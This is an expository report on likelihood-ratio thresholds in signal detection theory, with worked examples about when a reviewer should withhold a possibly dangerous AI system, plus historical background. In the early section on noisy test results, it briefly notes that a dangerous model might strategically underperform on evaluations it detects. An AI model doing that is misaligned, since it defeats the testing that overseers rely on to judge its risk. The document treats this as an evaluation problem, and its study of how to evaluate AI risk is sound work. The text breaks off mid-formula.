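# The Bayes-optimal likelihood-ratio threshold in signal detection theory, and its use in judging whether an AI system is dangerous

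## Two states, two actions and four outcomes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to choose between two possible states of the world when the evidence is noisy. It applies to anyone who has to answer yes or no and can be wrong either way, such as a sonar operator deciding whether a sound is a submarine. Engineers and statisticians developed the theory around the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists made it their standard model of perception, and medicine uses it to choose thresholds for diagnostic tests. Its central result is that the decision-maker should calculate how many times more probable the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent, and say yes if that ratio is high enough. The threshold depends on how rare the condition is and how bad each kind of mistake is. The value that minimizes the average loss is called the Bayes-optimal likelihood-ratio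 threshold, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem connects evidence to probability.

A company or regulator judging whether an AI system is too dangerous to release appears to face a decision of this form.

### The reviewer's problem

A reviewer must decide whether to withhold a new AI system, which is either dangerous or safe. The reviewer cannot observe which it is and has only test results, such as the system's answers to a few hundred risky prompts or the logs of an attempt to make it misbehave. Danger may well come in degrees, so this two-state division is open to dispute. Recent work on AI testing starts from similar assumptions. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) sorts candidate models into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and treats that label as a fact about the candidate that the tests detect only imperfectly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur,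 2026) compares a hypothesis of elevated risk with one of acceptable risk.

Test results are noisy because safe and dangerous systems can produce the same ones. A safe system may give an alarming answer to an oddly worded prompt. A dangerous one may behave well throughout testing, perhaps because, as Kaur points out, models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the general problem with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure inside the eye. In its example, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 on the pressure scale and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Reading the gauge more carefully does not remove this overlap. Better evidence can shrink it, but as long as any remains, every decision policy will sometimes be wrong.

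Two of the four outcomes are correct and two are errors. Acting means treating the system as dangerous, by withholding it, restricting it or withdrawing it after release.

| | Reviewer acts | Reviewer does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **System is dangerous** | Hit | Miss |
| **System is safe** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

According to Ashby and Wenger's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2023), the names of the four outcomes seem to come from the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine.

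The hit rate is the share of dangerous systems on which the reviewer acts. It is easily confused with the share of withheld systems that turn out to be dangerous, which can be far lower. The miss rate, b, is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of safe systems on which the reviewer acts. Together, a and b fully describe the reviewer's performance, because subtracting each from one gives the other two rates. A reviewer who becomes more willing to act, using the same tests, will miss fewer dangerous systems but stop more safe ones. Swets and colleagues treat this trade-off as inevitable for evidence of a given quality.

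### From evidence to probability

The prior probability is how probable the reviewer thinks danger is before looking at any results. If there is a population of comparable cases, the prior can be the base rate, the share of those cases that are dangerous. Otherwise, the prior is a judgment. It is convenient to write the prior as odds. For example, if P(dangerous) is 0.1, the prior odds against danger, P(safe)/P(dangerous), are 9 to 1.

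Then the results come in. Call them x. The likelihood of a state is the probability of getting x if that state is the true one. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, remarks that these probabilities are in a sense backwards for the person deciding, who already knows x and wants to know the state. They are still the right place to start, because what matters is how they compare. The likelihood ratio makes the comparison (the vertical bar reads "given"):

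LR(x) = P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe)

In the glaucoma example, the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for normal eyes at a pressure of 30, so the likelihood ratio there is about 2 in favour of disease. At 20, the curve for diseased eyes is about half as high as the curve for normal eyes, so the ratio is about one half. A ratio of 1 would not change the doctor's opinion.

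Bayes' rule turns this into a probability of the state. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

P(dangerous | x) / P(safe | x) = LR(x) × P(dangerous) / P(safe)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds on danger, meaning the odds after taking the evidence into account. It equals the likelihood ratio divided by the prior odds against danger.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems that come up for review are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds after a flag are 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or 47 percent. The test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so most flagged systems are safe even though the hit rate is 80 percent. If the test raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, and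 the probability of danger falls to 2.4 percent (20 of the 830 unflagged systems).

When few candidates are acceptable, even one that passes strong tests can have a substantial chance of being flawed. Pollanen gives an example with 500 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from one training run, of which only 10 meet the requirement for deployment. Each checkpoint has to pass twelve tests. A single test wrongly passes a flawed checkpoint 30 percent of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5 percent of the time, and the tests' errors are somewhat correlated. On those assumptions, 93.7 percent of the checkpoints that pass all twelve tests are acceptable, so roughly one in sixteen is still flawed. This is true even though passing all twelve reduces the odds of a flaw by a factor of more than 700, from 49 to 1 to about 1 to 15.

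Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how probable the result is for both high-risk and acceptable systems. Kaur imagines an attack procedure that draws harmful output from 90 percent of high-risk systems. If it also succeeds against 90 percent of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result does not help distinguish them. A clean result can also be weak evidence. Kaur takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and supposes that an elevated-risk system answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable one half as many. A run with no harmful answers then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is very weak evidence that the system is acceptable. If both rates are ten times higher, the same clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07.

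### Evidence, belief and action

People who argue about a test result are often addressing different questions. *Statistical Inference and the Plethora of Probability Paradigms* (Taper, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay, 2019) builds on the work of the statistician Richard Royall and separates three questions: whether the data favour one model over another, what one should believe given the data, and what one should do. The reviewer can answer the first with the likelihood ratio and the second with the posterior odds, but also needs the costs to answer the third.

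Royall's own example shows that strong evidence for a hypothesis need not make someone believe it. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt (2014)*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, uses the example to attack his position. Someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. This was certain if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds, but had a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck is normal. The likelihood ratio in favour of the trick deck is therefore 52, and any other card would have favoured a trick deck made up of that card just as strongly. Royall accepted this and held that the card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal one. He thought that anyone who remains unconvinced is reporting a belief, which is separate from what the evidence supports.

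One can share the critics' discomfort and still use likelihood ratios, because Bayes' rule combines them with prior probabilities. If one deck in 10,000 consists only of aces of diamonds and the rest are normal, drawing an ace of diamonds raises the probability of a trick deck to only about half a percent. If trick decks instead come in all 52 varieties equally often, a trick deck of unknown variety shows the ace of diamonds with probability 1 in 52, the same as a normal deck, so the likelihood ratio for "some trick deck" is 1. A reviewer should define "dangerous" before reading the transcripts, because someone who reads them first and then thinks of a danger that would have produced exactly those words can get a very large ratio even if the system is safe.

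Taper and colleagues also report Royall's convention that a likelihood ratio above 8 counts as strong evidence and one between 1 and 8 as weak. This may be a reasonable way to grade evidence, but it would be a poor rule for releasing AI systems, because the cutoffs don't depend on how common danger is or how bad a mistake would be.

### When to act

To choose an action, the reviewer also needs to assign a loss to each error. The expected loss of an action is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 20. The flagged system above has a 47 percent probability of being dangerous, so withholding it has an expected loss of 0.53 × 1 = 0.53, and releasing it has an expected loss of 0.47 × 20 = 9.4. The reviewer should therefore withhold it. For the system with no flag, the expected loss is 0.98 for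 withholding and 0.48 for releasing, so the reviewer should release it.

A general rule gives these answers without a fresh calculation each time. Act when the evidence favours danger by more than the prior odds against danger, scaled by how costly a false alarm is compared with a miss:

LR(x) > [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold, β*. A few lines of algebra prove that no other rule has a lower expected loss. In the example, β* is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45. The flag's likelihood ratio of 8 is well above this threshold, and the clean result's ratio of 0.22 is below it.

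Each cost in the rule is a net cost, measured against the correct decision in the same state. Suppose that releasing a safe system is worth 10 units and that withholding any system costs 2 in delay and staff time. A false alarm then has a net cost of 12. If a dangerous system does 242 units of harm once released, the net cost of a miss is 240, because withholding the system would have cost 2 units anyway. The cost ratio is 12/240, which is the 1 to 20 used above.

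The reviewer needs more evidence when dangerous systems are rare, because the prior odds raise the threshold. If the cost ratio stays at 1 to 20 but only one system in 100 is dangerous, β* rises to 4.95. A flag is still enough reason not to release a system, even though a flagged system is now more than 90 percent likely to be safe. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about 50, and the reviewer should release flagged systems along with the rest. The cost ratio lowers the threshold when misses are worse than false alarms. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which raises the threshold, but missing one is a disaster while a false alarm only annoys a passenger, which lowers it. A reviewer of AI systems may well be in the same position, and the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio sets the threshold.

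When that product is below 1, a reviewer with no evidence, and so a likelihood ratio of 1, should withhold the system. At β* = 0.45, release makes sense only if the test results are more than 2.2 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Kaur's clean run of 520 prompts would not be enough at the lower pair of harm rates, where its likelihood ratio of 0.77 is still above 0.45, but it would be more than enough at the higher pair.

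The rule also shows when a test is not worth running. If one system in ten is dangerous and the reviewer uses the test described above, the result affects the decision only when a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the reviewer should release even flagged systems, and above it the reviewer should withhold even unflagged ones. In both cases the result can still be evidence about whether a system is dangerous, but it doesn't change the decision.

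### β and "conservative"

The letter β often stands for a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but statisticians also use it for the probability of a Type II error, which is the miss rate. Landy's chapter uses it in both senses. Ashby and Wenger use β for whatever threshold an observer actually applies, which may not be the optimal one. Here β appears only in β*, the optimal threshold, and the error rates are a and b.

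"Conservative" is a worse term because it has two meanings. Landy uses it for an observer who sets a high threshold and is reluctant to say yes. In research on how people place their cutoffs, it also describes someone who moves the cutoff from the neutral point towards the optimum, in either direction, but not far enough. This report uses only the second meaning, in the phrase "conservative cutoff placement". Swets and colleagues' terms, "strict" and "lenient", are better for high and low thresholds. A strict threshold requires more evidence before the reviewer acts. Even these terms can confuse when the decision is whether to release an AI model. Pollanen's "stricter gate" requires a model to pass more tests before release. Acting here means withholding the model, so a stricter gate is a more lenient threshold.

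## Deriving the threshold from expected loss

The rule of acting when the likelihood ratio exceeds β* follows from Bayes' rule and a little algebra, once the reviewer has assigned a loss to each of the four outcomes. One way to prove it is to work out which action has the lower expected loss given a single test result. A longer proof compares whole policies, where a policy is a list of the results on which the reviewer will act, and finds the one with the lowest expected loss. This proof also shows how much a wrong threshold increases the expected loss.

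Both start from four costs: C_hit, C_miss, C_FA (for a false alarm) and C_CR (for a correct rejection). A benefit counts as a negative cost. In the earlier example, C_hit and C_FA were both 2, C_CR was −10 and C_miss was 242.

### One result at a time

Suppose the reviewer has seen a result x. Acting produces a hit if the system is dangerous and a false alarm if it is safe. Weighting each cost by its probability gives

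expected loss of acting = P(dangerous | x) × C_hit + P(safe | x) × C_FA

Not acting produces a miss or a correct rejection:

expected loss of not acting = P(dangerous | x) × C_miss + P(safe | x) × C_CR

The reviewer should act if the first quantity is smaller than the second:

P(dangerous | x) × C_hit + P(safe | x) × C_FA < P(dangerous | x) × C_miss + P(safe | x) × C_CR

Now move the terms for a safe system to the left and the terms for a dangerous one to the right:

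P(safe | x) × (C_FA − C_CR) < P(dangerous | x) × (C_miss − C_hit)

The brackets contain the two net costs. Write F for the net cost of a false alarm, C_FA − C_CR, and M for the net cost of a miss, C_miss − C_hit. As long as M is positive, dividing both sides by P(safe | x) × M gives

P(dangerous | x) / P(safe | x) > F / M

So the reviewer should act when the posterior odds on danger exceed the cost ratio. By Bayes' rule, those posterior odds equal LR(x) × P(dangerous) / P(safe). Substituting this, and multiplying both sides by P(safe) / P(dangerous), gives the rule:

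LR(x) > [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [(C_FA − C_CR) / (C_miss − C_hit)] = β*

Landy goes through the same steps with payoffs in place of costs.

This gives the best action after one result, but a policy must cover every possible result. A policy's expected loss is the average of the expected losses after each result, weighted by how often that result occurs. *Hypothesis Testing* (Oppenheim and Verghese, 2010) takes this average for the case where all errors count equally. The reviewer's action after one result doesn't affect the loss after another, so choosing the action with the lower expected loss after each result minimizes the expected loss of the whole policy.

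That last step would fail if one decision limited the options for another. A regulator with enough staff to restrict only five systems a year might have to leave a sixth unrestricted even though its likelihood ratio is above β*.

### All results at once

For the second proof, let R be the set of results on which the reviewer acts. With a hit rate of 1 − b and a false-alarm rate of a, the total expected loss is

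Loss(R) = P(dangerous) × [C_hit × (1 − b) + C_miss × b] + P(safe) × [C_FA × a + C_CR × (1 − a)]

The first square bracket equals C_miss − M × (1 − b), because each hit saves M compared with a miss. The second equals C_CR + F × a, because each false alarm adds F to the cost of leaving a safe system alone. Therefore

Loss(R) = P(dangerous) × C_miss + P(safe) × C_CR − P(dangerous) × M × (1 − b) + P(safe) × F × a

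The first two terms are the expected loss of never acting, and the choice of R has no effect on them. The hit rate is the integral of P(x | dangerous) over R, and the false-alarm rate is the integral of P(x | safe) over R. (For a continuous measurement these are probability densities. For separate outcomes, as Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, notes, sums replace the integrals.) Since both integrals run over the same set, they combine into one:

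Loss(R) = Loss(never act) − ∫ over R of [P(dangerous) × M × P(x | dangerous) − P(safe) × F × P(x | safe)] dx

Each result in R lowers the loss if its square bracket is positive and raises it if the bracket is negative. The best R therefore contains every result with a positive bracket and none with a negative one. Dropping a positive result or adding a negative one can only make the total worse. And the bracket is positive exactly when

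P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe) > [P(safe) × F] / [P(dangerous) × M]

which is LR(x) > β* again.

Tanner, in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (1961), reports this argument and credits it to Fox, though statisticians already had the result in another form. Fox's version looks different because it has no costs in it. The problem is to choose the set that makes the hit rate minus W times the false-alarm rate as large as possible, where W is some weight. Taking P(dangerous) × M outside the integral shows that this is the same problem, with W equal to β*:

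Loss(R) = Loss(never act) − P(dangerous) × M × [(1 − b) − β* × a]

A policy is therefore better than never acting only if its hit rate is more than β* times its false-alarm rate. If β* is 50, acting on a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous systems but also flags 2 percent of safe ones is worse than never acting.

Van Trees (2001), in *Classical Detection and Estimation Theory*, starts from the opposite policy, always acting, and removes results from R one by one until only those worth acting on remain. He points out that all the data processing goes into computing the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the priors or the costs. An engineer can therefore build the whole processor and leave the threshold adjustable, which is useful because the priors and costs are often "merely educated guesses". A thousand transcripts reduce to one number, just as a single voltage does. However,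 both proofs assume that the reviewer knows P(x | dangerous) and P(x | safe) exactly.

### Only differences in cost matter

The four costs affect the threshold only through F and M. If a dangerous system would do 50 units of harm whether or not the reviewer acts, C_hit and C_miss both go up by 50. Their difference stays the same, so the threshold doesn't move, even though the situation is worse.

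Using the full cost of each error, instead of how much more it costs than the correct decision, can change the threshold a good deal. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses estimates of the costs of screening for lead poisoning. A missed case costs $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so the net cost of a miss is $1,798. A false alarm costs $168 and a correct all-clear $63, so the net cost of a false alarm is $105. With 12 percent of those screened affected, β* is (0.88/0.12) × (105/1,798), or 0.43. The full costs would give (0.88/0.12) × (168/6,159), or 0.20, and someone using that threshold would treat patients on a likelihood ratio less than half as large.

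Costs can also be wrong because they are measured from different baselines. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a cost table published with a set of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 0 to each correct decision, 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to lending to one who defaults. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. Elkan compares lending to four good customers with lending to one good and one bad customer and refusing one of each. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 5, the first case should leave the bank 8 units better off than the second, but the table gives a difference of 6.

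This particular mistake doesn't change the threshold, though. With refusals at 0, the bank gains 1 by lending to a good customer and loses 5 by lending to a bad one, so F is still 1 and M is still 5. The baseline can differ between states without affecting the decision, as long as the two costs within each state are measured from the same baseline.

If they don't, the decision can change. Suppose the AI reviewer assigns a loss of 2 units to a false alarm, for delay and staff time, and 0 to a correct rejection, because a correct decision causes no loss. This omits the 10-unit benefit of releasing a safe system, so F falls from 12 to 2. At a prior of 10 percent, β* drops from 0.45 to 0.075. The unflagged result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.22, is now above the threshold, so the reviewer withholds every system.

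### When acting does not help

The first proof divided by M, which is valid only if M is positive. Textbooks usually assume that each error has a greater loss than the correct decision in the same state. This assumption can be false, though it seems obvious.

Kaivanto and Steel point out that if a disease has no effective treatment, detecting it saves little, so the net cost of a miss, M, is small however terrible the disease is. As M shrinks towards zero, β* grows without limit. Similarly, if an AI system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already on thousands of private computers, withdrawing the official version might prevent almost none of the harm. A reviewer who decides against withdrawal for this reason may still think the system is dangerous. Another response, such as warning the likely victims, would have its own C_hit and so its own threshold.

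M can be negative. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, considers a court deciding whether the maker of an anti-nausea drug is liable for birth defects. Liability would keep similar drugs off the market. Page puts the drug's benefit at $300 million and the harm, if it does cause defects, at $1 billion. A false alarm loses the benefit, so F is $300 million. After a miss, the harm occurs but patients still get the benefit, so M is $700 million. If the benefit exceeded the harm, M would be negative, and Page concludes that the court should then not find liability even if it were certain that the drug caused defects.

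Going back to the inequality before the division, P(safe | x) × F < P(dangerous | x) × M, gives the best policy in each case:

| Net cost of a false alarm (F) | Net cost of a miss (M) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Act when LR(x) > β* |
| Positive | Zero or negative | Never act |
| Zero or negative | Positive | Always act |
| Negative | Negative | Act when LR(x) < β* |

Elkan states the two middle cases and leaves the last to the reader. In the last case M is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. This happens only if acting makes the outcome worse when the system is dangerous and better when it is safe. The most likely explanation is that someone has swapped two labels in the cost table.

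Anyone who puts the formula in a spreadsheet can get the second row wrong. If F is positive and M is negative, β* is negative and every likelihood ratio exceeds it, so following the formula would mean acting on every system when the best policy is never to act.

### The same rule as a probability

Many people find it easier to think about how probable danger is than about likelihood ratios. Let p be the posterior probability of danger, P(dangerous | x), so that the posterior odds are p / (1 − p). The condition from the first proof becomes

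p / (1 − p) > F / M

Multiplying out gives p × M > (1 − p) × F, then p × (F + M) > F, and finally

p > F / (F + M) = p*

If correct decisions incur no loss, p* is C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). The prior does not appear in p* because the reviewer has already used it to calculate p. When the loss from a miss is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, p* is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

Calculating the threshold p* requires both costs. If a miss costs 80 and the cost of a false alarm is unspecified, p* could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a false alarm costs 20, p* is 0.2. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises in which the model must state which of the two costs is missing, if any, before it reasons about the case.

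In Page's drug case, p* is 300/1,000, or 0.3. A court that saw a 45 percent chance that the drug causes defects should still find liability, even though it thought the drug probably harmless. Page also imagines 1,000 such cases. In 300 of them the court puts the probability at 0.1, in 500 at 0.4 and in 200 at 0.8. Finding liability in the last two groups leads to an expected 340 false alarms and 30 misses. Requiring a probability above one half would cut the false alarms to 40 but raise the misses to 230, and with Page's dollar figures the expected cost of error would rise from $123 billion to $173 billion.

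Page recommends that a reviewer who is unsure of the probability use the mean. Suppose a reviewer with a p* of 4.8 percent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the right figure for this system is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is 30 percent. The mean is 6.8 percent, so the reviewer should act. If the reviewer instead asked whether the figure was "more likely than not" below the threshold, the answer would be yes, and they would not act. Page warns that this test is biased towards laxness when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

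### Where the burden of proof lies

With no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the rule is to act if β* is below 1. This is the same as acting if the prior probability of danger is above p*. Oppenheim and Verghese begin with this case and choose the more probable hypothesis, which is optimal when both errors are equally bad and p* is one half.

The default decision determines who has to produce evidence, and β* determines how strong that evidence must be. If β* is 4.95, the reviewer should release the system unless someone produces results at least about five times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. If β* is 0.45, whoever wants the system released has to produce the evidence. When the loss from a miss is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, the default switches at a prior probability of danger of 1 in 21.

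Kaur writes the rule from the developer's side and reaches the same threshold. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing a high-risk system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, has a β* of 0.01. The burden of proof is then on the developer, who needs test results at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable system as from a high-risk one. If high-risk systems answer one prompt in 100 harmfully and acceptable systems half as many, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough, which is easy to achieve. If the high-risk rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the developer needs about 92,000 such prompts, which is not easy.

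So under this rule, anyone who holds that developers must prove their systems safe is committed to a β* below 1. They can defend that with a high prior, a low cost ratio or some combination. Page lists other reasons lawyers give for placing the burden on one party, such as its easier access to the facts. Easier access seems to me a good reason to make a developer run the tests, but it doesn't settle what the reviewer should do if nobody has run them.

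A missing test result can itself be evidence. If developers of dangerous systems are twice as likely to refuse a test as developers of safe ones, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 2.

### An example with three possible results

Suppose that 1 percent of systems are dangerous, that a miss causes 20 times the loss of a false alarm, and that correct decisions cause no loss. As before, β* is 99/20, or 4.95. A test has three possible results. The last column shows how much acting on each result adds to the expected loss, where a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit. This amount is the bracketed expression from the second proof with its sign reversed.

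| Result | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards | Change in expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25% | +0.7520 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 2.0% | +0.0885 |
| Alarming | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.2% | −0.0505 |

Only the alarming result has a likelihood ratio above the threshold of 4.95, so withholding a system lowers the expected loss only when its result is alarming. Releasing every system has an expected loss of 0.200 per system, because 1 percent of systems are dangerous and releasing one of those loses 20 units. Withholding the systems with alarming results reduces the expected loss to 0.150. Withholding those with ambiguous results as well raises it to 0.238, which is worse than releasing every system untested. Withholding every system has an expected loss of 0.990.

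In a group of 10,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, 50 dangerous systems and 495 safe ones would produce the alarming result. Stopping the 50 avoids 1,000 units of loss, and stopping the 495 adds 495. Another 30 dangerous systems and 1,485 safe ones would produce the ambiguous result, so stopping them too would add 1,485 units of loss to avoid 600.

More than 90 percent of the systems that the reviewer is right to withhold are safe, as was true of the flagged systems earlier. Elkan makes the same point about a bank, which can be right to decline a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

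How much does the answer depend on the 1 percent? For any fixed policy, the expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the prior, and the best policy is whichever line is lowest. Keeping the cost ratio at 1 to 20:

| Prior probability of danger | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Never act |
| 0.5% to 2.4% | Act on alarming results |
| 2.4% to 16.7% | Act on alarming and ambiguous results |
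| Above 16.7% | Always act |

The reviewer therefore doesn't need to know whether the prior is 0.6 or 2 percent. A larger error in the prior does raise the expected loss. If 5 percent of systems are dangerous and the reviewer still acts only on alarming results, the expected loss is 0.548, compared with 0.390 for the best policy.

Two policies tie at the boundary between two rows. If exactly one system in 41 is dangerous, β* is 2, the same as the likelihood ratio of the ambiguous result, so acting on ambiguous results and ignoring them both have an expected loss of 0.293. In a tie, Landy's observer says yes, while Kaur's regulator deploys the model. Brown (2011) adds in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* that any random mixture of tied policies has the same expected loss. Acting on ambiguous results still raises the hit rate from 50 to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent,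 but the two changes cancel in the expected loss.

### Common mistakes

Either ratio is easy to invert by mistake. With the cost ratio inverted, the threshold in the example becomes 99 × 20, or 1,980, and the reviewer never acts. With the prior odds inverted, it becomes about 0.0005, and the reviewer always acts. Published notation is also inconsistent. Landy uses "prior odds" for the odds against the condition, while Kaur uses it for the odds in favor. Kaur's loss ratio is the cost of a miss over the cost of a false alarm, the reverse of the cost ratio in β*. Each author's formula is correct, but using one author's prior odds in the other's formula gives the wrong answer. A quick check is that β* should fall when a miss becomes worse and rise when danger becomes rarer.

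Another mistake is to count the prior twice. A reviewer works out the posterior odds after an alarming result, 10 to 99, and compares them with 4.95. The odds are far too low, so the reviewer releases the system. But the prior is already in both numbers, and this reviewer would in effect need a likelihood ratio of about 490 before acting. Leaving the prior out altogether, by comparing the likelihood ratio with the cost ratio of 0.05, leads to withholding every system. Each measure of the evidence has its own threshold:

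| Measure | Compare it with | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | β* | 10 > 4.95 |
| Posterior odds on danger | Cost ratio, F/M | 0.101 > 0.05 |
| Posterior probability of danger | p* | 0.092 > 0.048 |

In Kaplow (2024), a central distinction for legal decision rules is between the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis and the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Courts commonly ask for the second. Reports on AI systems could give either, and a reader has to know which. Suppose an evaluator writes that testing has raised the probability of danger from 5 to 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is well above a p* of 4.8 percent, but it depends on the evaluator's prior. A reviewer can remove that prior by dividing the evaluator's posterior odds of 1 to 4 by the prior odds of 1 to 19, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.75. For a reviewer whose own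 prior is 1 percent, this is just below the threshold of 4.95, so the system should be released.

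## From hypothesis testing and radar to Green and Swets

Jerzy Neyman in Warsaw and Egon Pearson in London published the likelihood-ratio test in 1933 for testing scientific hypotheses. Their version used neither losses nor prior probabilities. Over the next three decades, other researchers added losses, built the test into a theory of radio receivers, and then used it to explain how people detect faint lights and sounds.

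### Fixing the false-alarm rate

When Neyman and Pearson wrote *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), a common way to test a hypothesis was to calculate how probable some feature of the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and to doubt the hypothesis if that probability was very small. They thought that no such calculation could by itself show whether a particular hypothesis was true. If the measurement is continuous, like the angle between two stars, every exact value has probability zero even when the hypothesis is true. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead to mistakes too often in the long run.

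A rule of this kind can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between these errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends, among other things, on whether the punishment is death or a fine. They left the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors.

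Their own approach was to fix one error rate and make the other as low as possible. For the AI reviewer, the hypothesis under test is that the system is safe, and rejecting it means acting. The reviewer picks a tolerable false-alarm rate and looks for the policy with the highest hit rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best policy is to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold t, where t is whatever value produces the permitted false-alarm rate. (Their paper has the ratio the other way up, so their constant k is 1/t.)

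We can see why by comparing this policy with a rival that has the same false-alarm rate but acts on some different results. The results on which both act add equally to both policies' rates, so we can ignore them. The results on which only the likelihood-ratio policy acts must then have the same total probability under safety, q, as those on which only the rival acts. Results in the first group all have ratios above t, so together they add at least t × q to the likelihood-ratio policy's hit rate. Results in the second group all have ratios of t or less, so together they add at most t × q to the rival's. The rival therefore can't have a higher hit rate.

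In the earlier example with three possible results, an alarming result had a likelihood ratio of 10, an ambiguous one 2 and a clean one 0.25. Each percentage point of false alarms therefore comes with 10 points of hits if the reviewer acts on alarming results, compared with 2 points for ambiguous results. If the false-alarm rate is limited to 5 percent, the reviewer can act on every alarming result and catch half the dangerous systems. Acting on a random third of the ambiguous results instead would produce the same false-alarm rate but catch only 10 percent of the dangerous systems. A limit of 10 percent would allow the reviewer to do both, for a hit rate of 60 percent.

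Neyman later wrote that the problem looked trivial in hindsight, though it had taken the two of them about five years. He remembered seeing how to set it up one evening in Warsaw, in the time it took him to reach the window and answer his wife, who had called from outside that it was time for a movie.

The lemma can improve a test without new data. Neyman and Pearson considered five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean, and asked whether its standard deviation was larger than a stated value. The usual test measured the spread around the sample's own average. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it missed a doubling of the standard deviation 49 percent of the time. The best test measured the spread around the known mean and missed the doubling 42 percent of the time.

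However, the lemma compares two fully specified hypotheses, and with more than one alternative there may be no single best test. For example, when testing whether a mean is zero, the best test against a higher mean rejects zero when the sample average is high, while the best test against a lower mean rejects it when the average is low. A reviewer who counts two very different kinds of system as dangerous could have the same problem.

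### Adding losses

The lemma does not specify which false-alarm rate to permit. Neyman and Pearson took up the role of prior probabilities in a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, added losses to the problem in work he began publishing in 1939 and collected in a book in 1950.

Wald's theory allows any number of states and actions. The risk of a decision rule in a given state is its expected loss if that state is the true one. One rule is better than another if its risk is lower in at least one state and no higher in any. Most pairs of sensible rules can't be ranked this way. A lenient reviewer has a lower risk if the system is dangerous, and a strict one has a lower risk if it is safe, so choosing between them requires another principle. Minimizing the average risk, weighted by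 the prior probabilities of the states, leads to β*. Wald also studied the minimax principle, which is to choose the rule with the lowest maximum risk.

Wald's contribution was a general theory that covered testing, estimation and, in his sequential test, the choice of when to stop collecting data. Others had already used losses and described testing as a decision. Neyman (1956), replying to an attack by the statistician Ronald Fisher, traced the "cost function for faulty judgments" to Laplace and then Gauss. Birnbaum (1977) points out that Neyman and Pearson had used the words "decide" and "decision" heavily since their first joint paper in 1928.

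### Signals in noise

A radar operator has to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, described the problem as deciding whether a voltage that varies over a fixed interval is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They proposed a receiver that computes the likelihood ratio for the voltage over the whole interval. The observer then reports a signal if the ratio exceeds a chosen level.

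A small example shows what such a receiver does. Suppose the signal, if present, is +1, −1 and +1 volts at three successive moments. The noise at each moment is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 volt. Write s for the signal voltages and x for the received ones. Dividing the probability density of x with the signal by its density without the signal gives

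LR(x) = exp(Σxs − ½Σs²)

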